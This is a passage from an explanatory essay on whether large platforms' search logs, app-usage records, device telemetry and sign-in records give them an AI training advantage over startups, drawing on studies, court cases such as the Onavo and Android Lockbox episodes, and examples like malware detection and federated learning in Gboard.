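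Several of the researchers have ties to the companies involved. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff previously worked at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. These ties run to both sides of the dispute, which is some reassurance. Jens Prüfer, who co-wrote the Cliqz study, also built the tipping model with Schottmüller and has long argued for mandatory data sharing. The German finance ministry paid for the Cliqz study.

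Two earlier studies of large search engines broadly support the shape of Bing's curve. One of them, *Scale Effects in Web Search* (Di He and colleagues, 2017), used logs of several hundred billion searches on two engines and found that the click-through rate rose with the number of past searches for a query, but by less and less. Allcott and colleagues estimate that going from 300 to 1,900 searches raised the rate by about 2 points in that study, compared with 1.5 points in their own.

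Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found similar gains in data from Yahoo, about 3 to 5 points between the first search for a query and the 5,000th, compared with 6.1 points on Allcott's curve. They also found that an engine learns faster from each search when it has more information about the person searching, for example from following that person's browsing. If that is right, a newcomer without long user histories would be at a disadvantage even with the same number of searches, and so would the privacy-minded engines that choose not to keep histories. It is unclear how much this matters for Google's results today. According to Klein and colleagues, a study of German users found that Google often adapts its results to the region but rarely to the person.

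### Why the two studies can both hold

Most of the difference between the Cliqz and Bing results comes from the size of the engines. Google has about eight times Bing's share of US desktop search, which is three doublings. If Google had 10,000 times as much data as a startup (an invented figure), the startup would be more than 13 doublings behind. Klein's ratings are consistent with this: on the rarest queries, Bing was only about a quarter of a point behind Google, while Cliqz was a full point behind. Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) found similar evidence in a field experiment with a smaller Chinese engine that had been receiving data from the market leader. When they cut off the data, clicks on the smaller engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6 percent, even though the engine could adjust its algorithm.

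The measures of quality differ too. Raters give a blank page the lowest score. The click-through rate is less precise, because some users read the answer on the results page and never click. Bing's 1.3-point gain is also an average over all searches, so the gain could be larger on rare queries and almost zero on common ones. Klein and colleagues could not use clicks, because no real users saw Cliqz's experimental results.

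The studies also count rare queries differently, and whether a query counts as rare depends partly on the size of the log. In Klein's data, rare queries make up 74 percent of searches, but the rare and rarest groups contain queries that users of Cliqz's software entered about once a week. Since those users were a small part of the German public, Google may have seen the same queries far more often. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7 percent of searches on Bing were for queries that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. In He's even larger logs, popular queries made up most searches.

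The studies conflict over popular queries. Cliqz's results for them stopped improving after it had used a fifth of its data, while Bing's curve shows no sign of levelling off up to about 10,000 searches per query. Perhaps people rating results on a seven-point scale can't see differences that show up in a large log. If so, the gains on popular queries may be real but too small to matter much to users.

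They also differ on whether better results attract users, which matters more for a startup. Klein and colleagues expect people to move to the engine with the highest quality, and their quality ranking of Google, Bing and Cliqz matches the order of market shares. They also note that market shares hardly moved after Microsoft built ChatGPT into Bing in early 2023, and take this as a sign that data matter more than algorithms. Allcott's experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that most Google users never try Bing and so wouldn't notice an improvement. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to stay with it afterwards, and many said it was better than they had expected. This seems the stronger evidence, because it shows what people did when they could choose freely.

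Neither team's results establish whether more data would improve search on phones. Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop search, where Bing is closest to Google in quality, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia noted. On mobile devices, Bing had 1.3 percent of queries and Google had 94.9 percent. More data might help Bing much more on mobile than on desktop, and the court ordered Google to share some of its logs partly for that reason.

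### What an outsider can build without such logs

Witnesses at the trial described an "80–20 problem". A company with enough capital can, in the short to medium term, build an index that answers 80 percent of queries. The other 20 percent are hard because the answers are on obscure pages, and an OpenAI witness said his company may not know those pages exist. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to answer 80 percent of queries from the company's own index.

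A search company needs more than click data, because it first has to find and store the pages. In 2025, Brave, a small browser company, was the only US firm besides Google and Microsoft with an index that could supply all of its own search results, according to Mehta. So building a general search engine without Google's logs is possible but rare.

A startup that doesn't want to build an index can buy search results, which the industry calls syndication. Google, Microsoft and Brave all sell them in the United States. This is enough for an engine that competes on privacy, design or a special audience, because the startup can answer rare queries about as Google or Bing would without any search logs of its own. But the startup depends on its supplier, and Google's contracts forbid customers from indexing or copying the results in bulk, so buying results doesn't by itself improve the startup's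 own engine.

Startups may have their best chance to compete in chatbots that search the web. Such a chatbot fetches pages from a search index and writes an answer from them, a process called grounding. It needs good pages, but once it has them, it doesn't need a record of which links earlier users preferred. When the judge asked what it would take to challenge Google as the default on Apple's browser, the Apple executive Eddy Cue answered that AI companies already had good enough language models and lacked only a larger index. A chatbot company without Google's logs is still at some disadvantage, because the logs help Google decide which pages to crawl, but it can partly make up for this by buying search results.

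Language models also reduce the need for click data in ordinary ranking. The court accepted this in its 2025 ruling, but found no evidence that the models could replace user data altogether. The two main studies are too old to show how far this has gone, as Klein's experiment took place in 2020 and Allcott's logs end in January 2023. RankEmbed did best on rare queries while using a hundredth of the earlier data, so the advantage that Cliqz's experiment measured may well be smaller today, though no published test has measured it with current models.

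Search over a limited collection, such as a law firm's files or a shop's own catalogue, depends even less on Google's records. Google's web logs contain few searches of that kind, and the firm that owns the collection can record its own users' clicks. A startup may have little data on these searches at first, but its competitors don't have much either.

General web search on phones is the hardest product to build without such logs. Phone users often search for nearby places or something that happened an hour ago, and Mehta found Google's advantage especially large for local, fresh and rare queries. A crawler can find a restaurant's website, but not how many people on the same street clicked on it this week.

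## What can app-usage records train, and who can collect them?

The maker of a phone's operating system can follow people from one app to the next, no matter who made the apps, whereas a search engine records only what people ask it. Reporters and courts have documented how Google and Facebook used app-usage records to watch their rivals. As training data, though, these records seem to matter less than search logs, partly because they contain so little about what people did in each app.

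### What the phone's log leaves out

Google can use Android's record of when apps are opened and closed to work out how often people use each app, for how long and in what order, and it can total these figures by country. Recent versions of Android can also add a short label to an event describing the kind of action a user took, according to Android Developers. But a Google spokesperson told The Washington Times (2020) that the interface through which Google obtains these records gives no information about activity inside apps.

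App-usage records don't show what people do inside an app, so they can't be used to train many products. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a US federal judge found that TikTok's algorithm builds its main feed by analysing what each user does in the app, and that people spend more than 70 percent of their TikTok time on that feed. A phone's log of an hour in TikTok doesn't include the videos the person watched. Google could learn from such logs that TikTok was popular, but could not use them to train YouTube to pick better videos.

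### Who sees what

| Who | What they can see | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Google, on Android phones that carry its services | Openings and time spent for all apps | A "usage and diagnostics" setting that the user has left on |
| An app's developer | Its own app only, including what people do inside it | Users |
| An app with usage access | Openings, closings and time spent for all apps on that phone | The user's permission, given in the phone's settings |
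| A mobile network | Which apps send traffic, and from where | Control of the network |
| A virtual private network (VPN) app | Traffic from all apps on that phone | A user who installs it and turns it on |

Mobile network traffic can show app use on a very large scale. In *Smartphone App Usage Prediction Using Points of Interest*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2017) examined a week of traffic from more than 6 million devices in Shanghai, whose users had opened over 10,000 different apps. Few startups could get such records without a partnership.

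A startup can realistically collect these records through an Android app with usage access, but the app starts with almost no history. Android keeps individual events for only a few days, so the app has to save its own copy from the day of installation. Someone who opens apps 100 times a day would need almost three weeks to produce the 2,000 openings that Fan and Liu's predictor could use.

Google is also adding a narrower option. Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026) shows a new query in a test version of Android from July 2026. The query returns the time spent in each app, has its own permission and reaches back only 30 days, according to Android Developers' *AppUsageDurationQuery*. That would be enough for an app that helps people cut their screen time. A developer with only this query couldn't train a next-app predictor, because the totals don't preserve the order in which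 apps were used.

Other operating systems are stricter. In OpenHarmony, an open-source system that Huawei started, the usage functions return the error "Not System App" when a non-system app calls them, according to the developer reference *Device Usage Statistics*. Apple gives developers no log comparable to Android's. Its Screen Time tools let a parental-control app block other apps and display usage, but Apple designed them to keep the underlying records from the developer. Apple has also acted against companies that obtained usage data by other means. In 2019 the US House Judiciary Committee asked it for documents on its decisions to remove or restrict five such apps, including OurPact and Qustodio, according to MacRumors' *U.S. House Committee Asks Apple to Send Info About App Store Policies* (2019).

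### Predicting the next app

Predicting which app a person will open next is the best-studied use of these records, and researchers have done it with data from very few people. For an early study, *On the Feature Discovery for App Usage Prediction in Smartphones* (2013), a phone company put a monitoring program on the phones of 50 volunteers. *CoSEM* (2021) used three datasets, which covered people's tasks, their searches and a telecom company's app traffic.

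The model in *MISApp* uses the last eight apps in a session, without a profile of the user. A session is a run of activity with no gap of more than five minutes. The model links each app to those that followed it one, two and three steps later, to learn routines such as checking a map, then a message, then the map again. It also uses the hour and, where the data include it, the kind of neighbourhood, and it gives extra weight to the last three apps. The researchers trained it on 90 percent of the people in two public datasets and tested it on the other 10 percent.

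| | Tsinghua App Usage (Shanghai) | LSapp (North America) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One week in April 2016 | September 2017 to May 2018 |
| People | 1,000 | 292 |
| Different apps | 2,000 | 87 |
| Records | 4.2 million | 3.7 million |
| Right when always guessing the most-used app | 18.4% | 28.0% |
| *MISApp*, first guess right | 54.6% | 81.5% |
| *MISApp*, right app among three guesses | 76.3% | 91.8% |

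Logs from about 260 people were therefore enough to train a model that correctly predicted the next app four times out of five for people outside the training data. This is higher than the 76 percent that Fan and Liu used as their benchmark on the same logs, although the two teams may have prepared the data differently. *MISApp* was only slightly more accurate for people whose earlier logs it had trained on, at 54.5 percent on the Shanghai data and 84.0 percent on the North American data. So a startup can serve a new user reasonably well from the first session, and it can train the model on a single graphics card.

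It isn't clear how much of this comes from training. In the test on new people, a rule that listed the apps a person had used most recently included the right app in its first three guesses 85 percent of the time on the North American logs. Three guesses may be good enough for loading apps into memory early. But the same rule scored only 39 percent in the test on familiar people. Its score shouldn't vary so much, because the rule involves no training, so the researchers probably applied it differently in the two tests.

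No published experiment seems to measure how accuracy changes as the training data grows from hundreds of people to millions. Predictions on the North American logs have little room to improve, and some of the remaining errors must come from people being unpredictable. Predictions on the Shanghai logs have much more room to improve, perhaps because those logs cover far more apps and only one week. Google might do much better there with longer histories from millions of people. But Fan and Liu's model did not use the apps' names, so having seen every app before may not help Google much.

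### Battery, app stores and install advertising

Google told The Washington Times that it used app-usage information for its Digital Wellbeing features, app discovery in the Play store, and Adaptive Battery, which gives more power to the apps people use most.

To save battery, Android sorts apps into "standby buckets" according to how recently a person used them and how soon they are likely to use them again. An app in the "active" bucket can work freely in the background. An app the person will probably open within hours goes in the "working set" bucket, and the system may postpone its background jobs. An app in the "rare" bucket also loses background network access except during short periods that occur at least once a day.

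A startup can't compete here even with every usage record Google holds, because an ordinary app can read its own bucket but can't put other apps to sleep. Google also may not need pooled records for the task, since a phone could make decent guesses from its owner's log alone.

App discovery is a better candidate for a training advantage. Suppose someone searches a store for "bus times" and installs one of two apps. The install record shows only that the app looked attractive. If the store's owner also sees usage, it can label the example with whether the person was still opening the app a month later, which is closer to what the next searcher wants to know. The advantage should be largest for obscure apps, since a startup's few thousand volunteers may include nobody who has them. Google hasn't published how much its rankings gain from usage records, so the size of the advantage is a guess.

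Install advertising, in which developers pay to have their app shown to likely users, works similarly. If 2 percent of people who see an ad for one app install it and 10 percent of those keep using it, the ad produces 2 lasting users per 1,000 views. If 1 percent install another app and 30 percent of those keep using it, its ad produces 3. An advertising company that knows only about installs would choose the first ad, even though the second produces more lasting users. Startups can get some of the missing data, because each advertiser knows who keeps using its own app and can report it. But advertisers can't report which competing apps a person already uses every day, which the phone's log records.

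Google did not mention advertising among its examples in 2020, but its privacy policy is broad enough to allow it. Two Android users had sued the company for collecting data on how often and how long they used other companies' apps. A federal trial judge at first doubted that an ordinary reader would take the policy's phrase "apps that use our services" to cover every app on an Android phone. In *Hammerling v. Google, LLC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the phrase unambiguously did, because the policy counts Android as a service. The judges added that developing competing products fell within Google's stated right to "develop new services" and to personalise content and ads. The decision isn't binding precedent. The European Union's Digital Markets Act also now restricts how the largest platforms use business customers' data to compete with them.

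### Android Lockbox

The users' complaint about competing products followed a 2020 report by the technology news site The Information on an internal Google program called Android Lockbox. According to the report's documents and sources, Google had for years used Android data to see how people used other companies' apps. Employees planning YouTube's rival to TikTok in India looked at how Indians were using TikTok and its competitors.

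According to 9to5Google, Google's Lockbox data covered app launches, session lengths and totals by country, without links to individual accounts. A team named "Magic Eye" used it to brief executives on how Google's apps compared with others. Access had some limits, as Google turned down at least one employee's request for the data. 9to5Google also reported that a US House subcommittee later investigated the program and called it "a covert effort".

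Google said it got the app-usage data only through the interface that Android had offered other developers since 2014. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that Google used the data mainly to improve the health of Android. He did not rule out using it to compete.

The point about equal access is right for a single phone. The spokesperson added that phone manufacturers can authorise developers too, so a startup might get access through a deal with one of them. But the point is much weaker across a population. Google asks for consent during phone setup, with a setting described as a way to "improve Android". A startup has to persuade people to install its app and then find a permission in the settings, and the people who do both may not resemble everyone else.

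### Onavo

Facebook had no operating system through which to collect app-usage records, so in October 2013 it bought Onavo, which offered a free VPN app called Onavo Protect. A VPN sends a phone's internet traffic through its own servers, so Onavo could log which apps people used, how often and for how long, along with the web addresses they visited.

In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms Inc* (Federal Court of Australia, 2023), the parties agreed that Meta had used anonymised, aggregated statistics from the Onavo Protect app for marketing, product improvement and commercial strategy. Internal company documents described the app as "a business intelligence tool". Australians installed it about 271,000 times between February 2016 and October 2017. Two Facebook subsidiaries admitted that they had promoted it as protecting users' data without properly disclosing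 that they would use the data for other purposes, and the judge ordered them to pay A$20 million in total.

Onavo's charts showed people sending well over twice as many messages a day on WhatsApp as on Facebook's mobile service, according to *Seized cache of Facebook docs raise competition and consent questions*. The UK Parliament published the charts in 2018 with other seized Facebook papers. Facebook bought WhatsApp for $19 billion. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee, concluded that the data had helped Facebook decide which companies to acquire, according to CircleID's *Facebook Used VPN App to Collect Competitive Data on App Usage* (2018). Facebook objected that the papers were only a selection, according to TechSpot's *Facebook denies UK allegations after Six4Three document dump*.

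In the other episode, Onavo's figures showed use of Snapchat slowing soon after Instagram copied Snapchat's Stories feature, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fingas relayed in *How Facebook Knew About Snap's Struggles Months Before the Public*. Facebook replied that it had disclosed the data collection and that companies had used similar market research for years.

Onavo could count Snapchat sessions but not see inside them, because Snapchat encrypted its traffic. Lawyers for advertisers suing Facebook (now Meta) quoted a June 2016 email in which Mark Zuckerberg asked for "a new way to get reliable analytics" on Snapchat. According to their letter in *Klein v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), Facebook then had some users install software that let its servers pose as Snapchat's and decrypt the app's analytics traffic. The lawyers say Facebook later did the same with YouTube and Amazon,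 and ended the program in 2019. They argue this was illegal wiretapping. These are one side's claims, but the lawyers quote internal documents. According to one, the panel informed "internal product development".

### Training or business intelligence?

None of this evidence shows that Facebook trained a model on Onavo's records. The documented uses are an acquisition, a copied feature and briefings for executives, all of which an analyst can support with a chart. The parent company also received the data as aggregated statistics, which would be useless for next-app prediction because a model needs individual sequences. Onavo's raw logs would have been suitable, and an algorithm could match them to Facebook accounts, so the company could probably have trained a model on them.

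Lockbox is less clear-cut. Briefing executives about TikTok was business intelligence, not model training. But Google said that usage data from the same interface fed Adaptive Battery and Play store discovery, which probably do rely on trained models. The competitive harm in the Indian case came from the briefing, not from the quality of anyone's models.

Market research needs far fewer records than training on rare cases. If 30 percent of people use an app, a random sample of 10,000 phones is enough to estimate that share to within about one percentage point, which is why companies can sell useful app statistics from panels of volunteers. A platform's scale helps it most in noticing young competitors early. If one person in 10,000 uses a small startup's app, the same sample would include about one user, while a log of 100 million phones would include about 10,000, enough to see whether they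 keep coming back.

Business intelligence can still lead to a training advantage later. If a platform notices a popular feature, copies it and wins the users, it also gets records of what they do inside the copy, which are the records that train feeds and recommendations.

### Which products are closed to startups?

Startups can't directly offer products that manage the battery or load apps into memory on Android or iPhones, because both tasks require control of the operating system. They can sell their methods to phone makers instead.

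On Android, a startup can build an app that suggests which app to open next, because it can replace the home screen and ask users for access to their app-usage data. On iPhones, Apple's restrictions make such an app almost impossible, and more training data wouldn't change that.

App discovery and install advertising remain open to startups but look harder. A startup could recommend apps within a narrow field, such as tools for nurses, where it can recruit enough users to learn which apps people keep. A startup that ranked all apps would be at a disadvantage on obscure ones. Better ranking of obscure apps is the most plausible training advantage that app-usage records give.

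Companies building a video service, a game or a messaging app can train on activity inside their own product, which the phone's log doesn't record. The danger to them from that log is that Google may see how fast they are growing before investors do.

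## What can operating-system and device telemetry train?

Phones and computers automatically send their makers reports on their condition, such as which drivers they run, whether an update worked, and what was in memory when a program crashed. This telemetry is mostly used for malware detection, fault prediction and keyboards. A large maker's lead looks hardest to match in malware detection, because most malicious files turn up on only one computer.

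### What the reports contain

Microsoft publishes the most detailed lists of the device data it collects. *Data collection summary for Windows* (2025) distinguishes required data, the minimum needed to keep a PC secure and up to date, from optional data, which users can decline to send. *Optional diagnostic data for Windows 11 and Windows 10* describes the optional data in more detail.

| | Required reports | Optional reports add |
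|---|---|---|
| Device | Manufacturer, processor, memory, settings | Battery drain, temperature, connected devices in detail |
| Software | Windows version, installed apps and drivers | Install dates, number of attempts, removals of an update |
| Faults | Whether an update installed, whether an app crashed | Crash dumps, which are copies of the computer's memory |
| Use | Nothing comparable | Which apps people launch, when, and for how long |
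| Browsing | Nothing comparable | Pages and search terms in Microsoft's browsers |
| Typing | Nothing comparable | Samples of typed, handwritten or dictated text |

The optional reports reveal much more about people, but Microsoft gets them from fewer machines. Microsoft's *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* says the company collects some of them from only a small sample of the devices whose users agreed. The reports are also small. In the Windows 10 era, a PC on a limited version of the optional setting sent about 2 MB at first and then 250 to 400 KB a day, according to Microsoft's *Enable data sharing for Desktop Analytics*.

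Android's optional "usage and diagnostics" reports cover app use, battery level and the quality of network connections, according to Google. Google also says that a phone with these reports turned off still sends the data it needs for system updates and security. iPhones send hardware details, performance statistics and usage data if the owner agrees, according to Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025). If location services are on, the reports may include where a call ended, which helps Apple find places with a weak signal.

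A startup can get telemetry about its own product, but only the maker of the device or operating system gets telemetry about the rest of the machine. Apple's *App Analytics & Privacy* allows Apple to give outside developers crash data and aggregated statistics on how people use their apps or similar ones.

### Malware detection

Reports for malware detection travel through Microsoft's antivirus program, Windows Defender, now called Microsoft Defender. It sends descriptions of suspicious files, and sometimes the files themselves, unless the user turns this off. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) gives the timing for one file, a piece of ransomware that a customer downloaded as "Chrome font.exe":

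1. At 03:53:21 the antivirus had no record of the file but found it suspicious. It stopped the file from running and sent a description to Microsoft's servers, which asked for a copy.
2. At 03:53:23 the upload finished.
3. At 03:53:28 a classifier had put the chance that the file was malicious above 95 percent, and the servers sent back a signature, a pattern that identifies the file.
4. At 03:53:29 the customer's PC quarantined it. From then on, Defender blocked the file on every customer's machine.

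The file, now labelled "malicious", can become a training example. Its features might include its size, how random its contents look, and what it did when the antivirus ran it in a simulated computer, all of which appear in Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018). At the time, Microsoft had about 30 models on its servers and updated most of them daily. A model trained on another model's labels can learn its mistakes, so a company needs other evidence too. Microsoft runs suspicious files in an isolated environment to observe their behaviour and has experts write detection rules. Coverage probably helps identify harmless files as well, because a program that has run on millions of PCs for a year without trouble is most likely safe.

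About 96 percent of the malware files that Defender blocked appeared once, on one computer. Attackers change each copy slightly so that a list of known files won't catch it. *Stuck Between a ROC and a Hard Place* (Stewart, 2017), a set of slides on Microsoft's antivirus, breaks down customers' encounters with malware by how many machines each threat hit. Threats that hit one machine made up 55 percent of encounters, and those that hit more than 1,000 made up 26 percent.

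Wide coverage helps with these two groups in different ways. For a widespread file, the first victim's report can protect everyone else, much as Google's table of clicks helps the next person who enters the same query. Suppose an attack reaches 1,000 PCs at random. A startup whose antivirus runs on one PC in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of missing it entirely, while a company that watches every PC sees it on the first PC it reaches. This advantage comes from live information, so better training wouldn't remove it.

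When a malicious file appears only once, there are no reports of it from other users, so a model has to recognise it from its resemblance to earlier malware. Training on many varied examples helps it do that, but its first guess can still be too weak to act on. In October 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded a fake Flash update that contained new ransomware. A neural network estimated the probability that the file was malicious at only 81.6 percent, according to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017). Microsoft counted 14 minutes from the first encounter until its antivirus protected customers.

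The scale has grown since then. Microsoft (2026) reports processing more than 165 trillion security signals a day and blocking 4.7 million new malware files. It argues that combining reports from devices, email and accounts reveals attacks that each source would miss alone. Microsoft sells security products, and these figures don't measure how much worse its detection would be with a tenth of the data. A rival can collect such reports without owning an operating system by installing its own software on customers' machines, but it needs to win those customers first.

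### What outsiders did with Microsoft's records

In December 2018 Microsoft released 9.4 GB of telemetry from 16.8 million devices for a public contest with $25,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions (Microsoft, 2018). Contestants had to predict from a machine's configuration, without seeing any files, whether it was likely to encounter malware.

*Predicting Malware and Protecting Windows Machines with Machine Learning* (2020) reports 8,921,483 machines labeled by whether they had encountered malware, and 7,853,253 in the test set. Each row described one machine in about 80 fields, including the antivirus version, the firmware manufacturer, the region, whether the machine had a touch screen, and whether its owner seemed to play games. Almost exactly half of the labeled machines had encountered malware, presumably because Microsoft had balanced the sample.

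Sokolov and Herndon, in *Predicting Malware Attacks using Machine Learning and AutoAI*, trained models made of decision trees, which classify a machine through a series of yes-or-no questions. They set aside a fifth of the labelled machines for testing, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Machines used for training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | 67.0% |
| About 1.4 million (average of five models) | 67.2% |
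| About 7.1 million | 68.0% |
| The same 7.1 million, split among five models that vote | 69.0% |

Training on 89 times as much data raised the score by one point, or about half a point for each tenfold increase. Having five models vote added another point without any new records. The 80,000-machine run used a smaller test, so chance could easily shift its score by 0.3 points, but scores clearly rose slowly as data increased. A startup with telemetry from 100,000 PCs would have scored almost as well as one with the entire release.

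The contest ranked entrants by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen infected machine a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5. *Advice on Microsoft Malware Detection kaggle competition*, a post one entrant wrote during the contest, implies that the leader then had about 0.71. Another entrant's project page, *microsoft malware*, suggests that the best final score among almost 2,500 teams was only about 0.676. Kaggle calculates the running and final rankings on separate parts of the test data, and the two parts probably differed. Some entrants had already noticed a mismatch between the training and test machines. Sokolov and Herndon describe one who dropped the fields that differed most and raised accuracy from 63.7 to 64.3 percent.

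Outsiders therefore gained little from these records even when Microsoft released them. Machine configuration isn't very informative about who will encounter malware, which often depends on what the user clicks. Microsoft may do better with histories and files that it didn't release, but that advantage would come from those records rather than from configuration data.

Models do far better when they can examine the files. In 2015 Microsoft released half a terabyte of malware for a contest to sort it into families. *Kaggle 'Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge' 3rd place solution* (Trofimov, Ulyanov and Semenov, 2015) reports a final score of 0.0040. The score is the same kind of loss used to train the next-app predictor, and it corresponds to giving the right family a probability of about 99.6 percent. Sokolov and Herndon also cite a study of Android apps that reached 96.8 percent accuracy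 with 21,306 malicious apps and 184,486 harmless ones, but a model that called every app harmless would have scored 89.6 percent.

A startup can use open collections like these to build a reasonable first detector, but not to keep it current, because attackers change their methods over time. A steady supply of new files matters more than the size of the archive.

### Faults and failed updates

Each Windows upgrade produces a training example that no one has to label. The features are the PC's hardware, drivers and apps, and the label is whether the upgrade worked. Microsoft uses these records to learn which device characteristics are associated with failure and to decide whether to offer a PC the same upgrade again. Its *Windows 11, version 26H1 required diagnostic data events and fields* gives a similar example, checking whether crashes are more frequent with a certain amount of memory or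 driver version.

A table of failure rates by driver can predict many upgrade failures. A trained model becomes useful when failures come from a combination of components, and finding rare combinations takes data from many PCs. Suppose upgrades normally fail on 1 percent of PCs but on 30 percent of those with a particular printer driver and graphics card, and one PC in 100,000 has both. Among a billion PCs, 10,000 have the combination. If Microsoft offers the upgrade to 1 percent of all PCs first, it reaches about 100 of them and sees 30 failures where it would expect one. It can then hold the upgrade back from the other 9,900. A company that monitors 100,000 PCs would have about one such machine, too few to detect the pattern.

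This is a training advantage, but few startups compete for the task, because only Microsoft issues Windows upgrades. A startup that manages office computers might want to predict which ones will break. It can collect detailed reports from its customers' machines, and for some parts it can start with public data. Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes daily health readings from the hard drives in its data centres, including which ones failed. Laptop drives may fail differently from those in a cool, steady data centre, so the startup would still have to adjust its model.

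### Keyboards that learn from typing

Keyboard models suggest the next word and correct mistakes. They learn from typed text much as language models do in pre-training, but typing also produces implicit feedback. If a keyboard changes "Mehta" to "Meta" and the user changes it back, the correction was probably wrong.

Microsoft collects typing samples from people who turn on a setting to improve typing. Before using the samples, it cuts the text into small pieces and removes email addresses, numbers, identifiers and information about the order of the pieces. This protects privacy, but a model trained on the pieces can't learn from whole sentences.

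Google trains models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, while leaving the typing on people's phones. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, describe the method, federated learning, and its use for next-word prediction, automatic correction and suggested phrases. In its basic form it works like this:

1. A server sends the current model to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's typing and calculates how much each parameter changed.
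3. The phone sends back the changes, without the text.
4. The server averages the changes, updates the shared model and begins another round.

If a parameter is 0.50 and three phones return changes of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03, the average change is +0.02 and the new value is 0.52. The model has then learned from all three people without Google collecting any of their messages.

The changes a phone sends can still reveal information about its user, for example when only one person types a certain name. Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution by having phones agree on random numbers that cancel out. For example, one phone adds 7 to its change and another subtracts 7, so the server can learn only the total.

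Differential privacy deals with what the total or the finished model might reveal. It limits how much any one person's data can alter the probability of any result. To achieve this, the system shortens any phone's set of changes that exceeds a fixed length, C, and then adds random noise to the sum. For a single noisy sum the privacy loss, ρ, is

ρ = C² / (2s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. In practice the loss accumulates over many rounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, trained more than twenty Gboard models with total values between 0.2 and 2, two of them with secure aggregation as well. All of Gboard's neural next-word models had such guarantees by then, and Google would require them for future ones.

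Differential privacy makes scale more valuable because the total noise doesn't depend on how many phones take part. In a hypothetical model with a million parameters, with C and s both set to 1, the noise has a length of about 1,000, the square root of a million. Averaged over 500 phones, it shrinks to 2, which is twice the largest average change the phones could produce in a single round. Averaged over 10,000 phones, it shrinks to 0.1. A startup with a few hundred users could run the same software but would learn very little at the same level of privacy.

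A startup without an app on people's phones can't use the method, since it has nowhere to run step 2. It could release its own keyboard, but it would have to persuade people to replace the one that came with the phone. It can still start as Xu and colleagues did, by training on public text, which is open to everyone. That first stage helped their models stay useful despite the noise.

### Apple's polls and invented emails

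Apple applies differential privacy before any report leaves the device. In a 2025 post, Apple explained how it learns what people request from Genmoji, which draws custom emoji from descriptions. It randomly polls phones whose owners share analytics to check whether a certain fragment of a request has appeared on them, and each phone sometimes sends a random answer.

With invented numbers, suppose that a phone answers truthfully half the time and otherwise flips a coin. If t is the true share of phones that have seen "dinosaur", the share answering yes is

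yes = t/2 + 1/4

A phone that has seen the word reports yes 75 percent of the time and one that hasn't reports yes 25 percent of the time, so a single answer doesn't prove whether the phone has seen it. But if 25.5 percent of all phones report yes, Apple can estimate that about 1 percent have seen the word. The typical error in that estimate is about 0.09 percentage points with a million phones, which is small enough to detect the word, but nearly 3 points with 1,000 phones, which is too large. Apple has set its own system to reveal a term only when hundreds of people use it.

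Polling doesn't work for whole emails, so Apple starts with invented ones. A language model writes many messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis. Apple turns each message into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of participating devices. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise added, which invented message is closest. Apple learns which messages are selected most often across all devices, and can write variations on them, perhaps replacing tennis with football, for another round. These messages help it create data to train or test features such as email summaries.

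Real emails determined which topics Apple included, though none of the resulting examples is a real person's email. A startup can generate emails with a language model just as easily, but it can't check them against the inboxes of a large, varied group of people. A few hundred volunteers would give it only a rough idea of what people's emails are about.

### Is this a general lead in AI?

Microsoft's former security chief, Bret Arsenault, argued that data gave defenders an advantage over hackers, and ITPro's *Big data is 'giving us an edge over hackers'* cites telemetry from more than a billion devices. That advantage is plausible for security, but it doesn't extend to AI in general, because most telemetry describes machines. A chatbot would learn almost nothing useful from lists of installed printer drivers, for example.

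Of all device telemetry, typing data most resembles a language model's usual training data, and the makers restrict it heavily. Microsoft breaks it into fragments, Google built its phone models on a base of public text, and Apple's policy is not to use private personal data or interactions to train its foundation models, the large general models behind its AI features. Optional Windows reports include some clicks on buttons and menus, but they are much less detailed than the full recordings of computer use that could train agents.

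Some telemetry is useful beyond the product that collects it. Microsoft uses aggregated browsing history from its browsers to tune Bing's search results, so its disadvantage in search data may be somewhat smaller than a comparison of search logs alone would show. It also reserves the right to use anonymised typing and speech data to improve language features across its products, not just keyboards.

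Federated learning could matter more if it extended to larger models. Phones' limited memory and power keep the models they can train small. Zhang and colleagues expect trusted execution environments to play a bigger role in features built on generative AI. Such environments are sealed areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. If they let Google train large models on private content without seeing it, the number of installed devices would matter much more than it does for today's keyboards.

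## What do sign-in records and social login reveal?

Sign-in records show which account entered which site or app, when, and from where. Every service with user accounts keeps these records for its own sign-ins. Identity providers such as Google and Facebook also record sign-ins to other companies' services that accept their accounts. Each record contains very little, but companies use them to train models that spot stolen passwords, and platforms can use them to link one person's activity across services for advertising.

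### One social login, step by step

Suppose the commuter finds a new recipe site and clicks "Sign in with Google". The button relies on OpenID Connect, a standard that many identity providers use.

1. The site sends the commuter's browser to Google, along with the site's own identifier and a list of "scopes", which name the information it wants. Auth0's *OpenID Connect Scopes*, a guide from a company that sells login software, gives three: one to confirm who the user is, one for profile details such as the name, and one for the email address.
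2. Google checks whether the browser is already signed in to a Google account and asks for the password if it isn't. The commuter agrees to share the details.
3. Google sends the browser back to the site with a short-lived code.
4. The site's server gives Google the code and receives an ID token, a signed message with an account identifier, the name and the email address.
5. The site creates an account and puts a cookie in the browser, so the commuter stays signed in.

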